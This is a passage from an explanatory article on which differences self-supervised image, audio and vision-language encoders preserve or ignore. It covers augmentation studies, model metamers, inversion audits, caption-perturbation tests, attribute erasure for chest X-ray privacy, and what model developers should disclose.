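Xiao and colleagues give the encoder several projection heads, each with its own embedding space and contrastive loss. To handle colour and rotation, they make four copies of each picture, labelled A, B, C and D. B has the same rotation as A but different colours, C has the same colours as A but a different rotation, and D differs from A in both.

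| Space | Training pulls towards A | Training pushes away from A |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores both | D | Other pictures |
| Keeps rotation | B | C, D and other pictures |
| Keeps colour | C | B, D and other pictures |

The encoder feeds all three heads, so it has to keep both colour and rotation. The supermarket checkout could then use the space that ignores both, and the sorting line could use the one that keeps colour.

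Adding rotation to ordinary contrastive training made orientation much harder to detect. Compared with ordinary training without rotation, using separate spaces raised a probe's accuracy at identifying orientation by about 4 points, to 65.2%, and lowered object recognition accuracy by less than a point. On 1,010 wildlife species, separate spaces raised accuracy from 39.5% to 41.7% when both models trained with the same alterations of colour, rotation and texture.

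Keeping more differences made the model less accurate on pictures with noise, blur and similar damage, at 45.4% against 47.4% for ordinary training with the same alterations. The method also needs an extra copy of each picture for every alteration it tracks. Xiao and colleagues say this adds little computation, because training does not have to calculate updates from the extra copies. The team that developed the prediction method considers the extra copies a real drawback, which grows with the number of alterations.

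*Seasonal Contrast* (2021) adapts the idea to satellite pictures, using one space that keeps seasonal changes and another that ignores them. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) does something similar for music.

### Training with crops alone

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, tested whether DINOv2 needs most of its augmentations at all. They compared four settings:

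- Original: the full list of alterations, applied to each crop separately.
- Shared: the same list, but every crop of a picture gets the same colour changes, blur and flip, so training does not reward the model for ignoring them.
- Crop and resize: only random crops, enlarged or shrunk to a standard size.
- Crop only: random crops at a fixed zoom.

All four also hide random patches of the picture. After training on 142 million pictures, the models scored 84.4%, 84.0%, 83.5% and 83.4% on ImageNet, in that order. In earlier work that trained SimCLR on ImageNet itself, removing every augmentation except resized crops lowered the score by 27.6 points.

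Results on less familiar tasks varied more. The models in the next table were trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. The X-ray scores are AUC × 100. The last column is the average cosine similarity between altered copies of a picture, so higher means more invariant.

| Setting | Traffic signs | Logos | Chest X-rays (VinDr) | Similarity of altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.3% | 80.1% | 80.0 | 0.69 |
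| Shared | 78.9% | 78.2% | 81.0 | 0.64 |
| Crop and resize | 76.3% | 80.8% | 80.8 | 0.58 |
| Crop only | 85.1% | 76.9% | 82.5 | 0.56 |

Removing the colour changes, blur and flips lowered accuracy on traffic signs by 4 points, and fixing the zoom then raised it by almost 9. The table therefore does not support crediting the gain to colour.

Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by giving the model more varied examples, which matters less when there are plenty of pictures. Crops of one picture usually have matching colours, so colour remained an easy clue in the last two settings, yet the models still learned well. Hiding easy clues, which Tamkin and colleagues proposed as the reason augmentations help, therefore seems unnecessary at this scale.

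The approach needs a lot of data and careful tuning. When the researchers trained on ImageNet's roughly one million pictures using settings meant for larger datasets, the crop-only model scored 46%. Retuning raised this to 73.5%. Larger networks also lost more from dropping the augmentations. A hospital with a few thousand scans could not expect the same results.

Training with crops alone removes some human choices, since nobody has to decide whether colour or sharpness matters. It still relies on the assumption that part of a picture should have a similar representation to the whole, and it makes the choice of pictures more important. The matching task favours features that differ between pictures. If almost every tomato in the collection is ripe, the shades that distinguish ripe from unripe do little to tell the pictures apart, and training does little to preserve them. Moutakanni and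 colleagues made a choice about data when they blurred all the faces in their web pictures. FairDeDup showed that even the rule for choosing among near-duplicates can affect how a model treats different groups. Part of the human choice therefore moves from a list of six alterations to a collection of 142 million pictures, which is harder to inspect.

### Metamers

A model can also acquire invariances that nobody intended. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such invariances without specifying them in advance. They used model metamers, which are artificial inputs that produce nearly the same response as a natural input at some stage of a model. To make one, they started with random noise and adjusted it until the model's response at that stage matched its response to a real photograph.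 Every later stage then matched too, because each stage works only from the output of earlier ones.

Groups of about 20 people sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Metamers matched at an early stage often still looked like the photograph. Many of those matched at the last stages of ten standard networks looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing on metamers from these stages. The networks recognised these images as well as the originals.

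Self-supervised models, including SimCLR and MoCo v2, had the same problem. None of the alterations on SimCLR's list turns a photograph into something like static, so the list does not reveal this invariance. Networks that recognise spoken words also produced metamers that people mostly could not understand.

Many of these invariances seem to be specific to one model. When people could not recognise a model's metamers, other models usually could not either. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that images matched to several models at once were easier to recognise, which suggests that the models share the invariances their task requires and differ in the rest.

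Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with tiny changes chosen to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural pictures. Training networks to rely less on texture did not help.

Metamers are good evidence that a model ignores differences people notice, but weak evidence about its mistakes in practice, because the photographs it is given won't look like static. A more targeted test could start from an image of a green tomato instead of noise and adjust it until the model responds as it does to a red one. If the tomato still looked green to people, the model would be ignoring the colour a grower needs to judge ripeness.

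### Rebuilding the input

An inversion audit tries to reconstruct an input from its representation. Glytsos and McFee (2026) did this for four audio encoders in *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?* VGGish and ConvNeXt were trained to classify sounds, CLAP to match sounds with text, and EnCodec to compress and restore audio.

For each encoder, the researchers fine-tuned the same music generator on about 220,000 tracks to rebuild five-second clips without vocals. Because a generator can produce convincing music even from a representation that contains little information, they checked whether each reconstruction was closer to its own source than to any of the other 26,366 test clips.

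| Representation | Own source ranked first | Overlap in musical tags |
|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 0.4% | 73% |
| CLAP, one vector for five seconds | 0.6% | 75% |
| CLAP, one vector per second | 2.4% | 77% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies averaged | 9.4% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies separate | 35.2% | 81% |
| EnCodec | 89.4% | 85% |

Random guessing would rank the right clip first about 0.004% of the time, so even VGGish keeps some detail about individual recordings. The tags, which a separate model assigned, suggest that the reconstructions preserved much of the music's general character, although two unrelated songs would also share some tags.

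The encoders differ in design and training data as well as in their objectives, so comparing two outputs of one encoder is more informative than comparing different encoders. ConvNeXt's score fell from 35.2% to 9.4% just because the researchers averaged its output over frequencies. CLIP's patch vectors and its summary vector differ in a similar way, so auditors have to specify which output they tested.

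A failed reconstruction does not prove that the information is gone, because the generator may have caused the failure. EnCodec's reconstructions identified the right source 100% of the time with its own decoder, compared with 89.4% with the shared generator.

### Changing a caption's wording or meaning

Paired tests start with a difference that somebody already cares about. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, took 40,000 pictures with five captions each and altered the captions in two ways. A paraphrase such as "a photo of a black dog" should hardly change how well the caption matches the picture. Changing "dog" to "cat", "black" to "red" or "two" to "five" should lower the score. If s is the similarity between a picture and a caption, then

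invariance error = average of |s(original) − s(paraphrase)|

positive rate = share of cases in which s(original) > s(changed meaning)

A good model has a low invariance error and a positive rate (how often it prefers the true caption) near 100%, where guessing would give 50%. For one version of OpenAI's CLIP, paraphrasing changed the score by 0.008 on average, while changing the meaning lowered it by 0.024. Its positive rate was 95% for objects, 83% for colours and 66% for numbers. The five CLIP-type models had overall positive rates of 87% to 91%.

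The test takes little work to run, but its automatic edits can introduce errors. Changing "two dogs" to "one dogs" produces bad grammar, which a model might penalise without using the picture. An edited caption may also still be true, for example if "cat" is changed to "dog" and the picture shows both.

Lee reports that two base versions of SigLIP preferred the true caption only 46% to 47% of the time, which is hard to believe given results from other tests. In *CompoSET* (2026), a base SigLIP model scored about 81% on SugarCrepe, where models also choose between a true caption and a slightly altered one. CLIP scored 78.6%, and guessing would give 50%. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports 86.0% for a base model of the newer SigLIP2 on the part of SugarCrepe that replaces words, while Lee reports 65% for a base SigLIP2.

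The low score may result from how the text was prepared. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* tells users to pad SigLIP's text to the maximum length, because the model was trained on padded text. Lee used each model's official preprocessing but does not mention padding, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Until somebody repeats the test with padding, the score is poor evidence that SigLIP ignores what captions mean.

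### Erasing an attribute on purpose

Sometimes a developer or hospital wants to add an invariance after training, for example to protect patients' privacy. Hospitals can share representations of X-rays instead of the pictures, but the representations may still reveal more than the recipients need. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ways to remove such information, using 19,237 chest X-rays. Recipients were supposed to be able to detect a collapsed lung but not a chest tube, which reveals past treatment.

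A standard method, LEACE, changes the representations as little as possible while making their average the same for patients with and without a tube. On the data used to fit it, no linear probe can then detect the tube better than chance. The problem is that tubes and collapsed lungs are correlated. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

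Suppose a diagnosis score is 1 for every collapsed lung and 0 for every healthy one. It averages 0.88 in the tube group and 0.11 in the other. One way to make the averages equal is to subtract 0.77 from everybody with a tube:

| Patient | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy lung, tube | 0 | −0.77 |
| Healthy lung, no tube | 0 | 0 |

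The averages now match, but the score has become worse in two ways. It barely separates a collapsed lung with a tube from a healthy lung without one. Anybody who knows the diagnosis can also now infer from the score who had a tube, which was not possible before. He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, a representation that still supports a linear diagnosis cannot hide the attribute both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis, even from linear probes.

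They therefore proposed TC-LEACE, a version that equalises the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The attackers in the tube column had access to the diagnosis and could use a small neural network.

| Representations | Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | Diagnosis, linear probe | Diagnosis, small neural network |
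|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.870 | 0.907 | 0.918 |
| LEACE | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.897 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.767 | 0.865 | 0.903 |

LEACE made the linear diagnosis much worse and left the tube fairly easy to detect. TC-LEACE avoided most of that damage but did not hide the tube any better. Another method, which subtracts the tube's average effect, made the tube easier for a neural network to detect than it was in the unchanged representations.

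The LEACE version would have passed two common checks. A linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5. An attacker who did not know the diagnosis scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. He and colleagues recommend testing with nonlinear attackers among patients who have the same diagnosis.

The medical result is based on one pair of attributes, and only 170 X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung. Tests on photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four encoders, support the warning about LEACE, which left 92% to 97% of the attackers' advantage over chance in place. In these tests, TC-LEACE's benefit was clear only for strongly associated attributes.

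### What should developers disclose?

Before building on a model, users would benefit from a statement of which differences it may miss. Here is one for an imagined encoder of food photographs, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alterations | Crops of 30% to 100% of the picture; flips in half of copies; hue shifts of up to 0.1 in 80% |
| Objective | Match two altered copies; no captions |
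| Data | 20 million web pictures, 70% from Europe and North America; near-duplicates removed with CLIP |
| Left or right (guessing: 50%) | Probe on summary vector 55%; on patch vectors 94% |
| Five grades of ripeness (guessing: 20%) | Probe on summary vector 41%; on patch vectors 68% |
| Alternative tested | Without hue shifts, ripeness rises to 83% on patch vectors and everyday objects fall by 2 points |
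| Largest known gap | Dishes from West Africa: 14 points below the average |
| Not tested | Medical pictures; people |
| Preparation | Resize to 224 pixels; keep colour |

From this, the owner of the sorting line would learn to use the patch vectors and to ask for the version without hue shifts. The entry on the alternative matters most for responsibility because, unlike the list of alterations, it shows that the developers compared their choice with another and knew who would lose from it. The entry on what nobody tested is also important, since without it users might assume there was no problem.

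The training settings for some models, including SimCLR, are already public in papers or code, but a grower is unlikely to read them and would not learn from them how well the model can still distinguish ripe fruit from unripe.

Model cards, the short descriptions that accompany many released models, would be a natural place for such a statement, but developers do not always write them. According to Hugging Face's *SigLIP (base-sized model)*, the team that released SigLIP did not write a card, so staff at Hugging Face, which hosts the model, wrote one instead. This single case does not show what most developers do.

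Disclosure matters most for models that customers can use only through a website or a paid API. Customers can run paired tests on these models, because such tests require only the model's answers. Probes and inversion audits require its representations, and the metamer method also requires its parameters, so customers depend on the developer to run those tests and publish the results.
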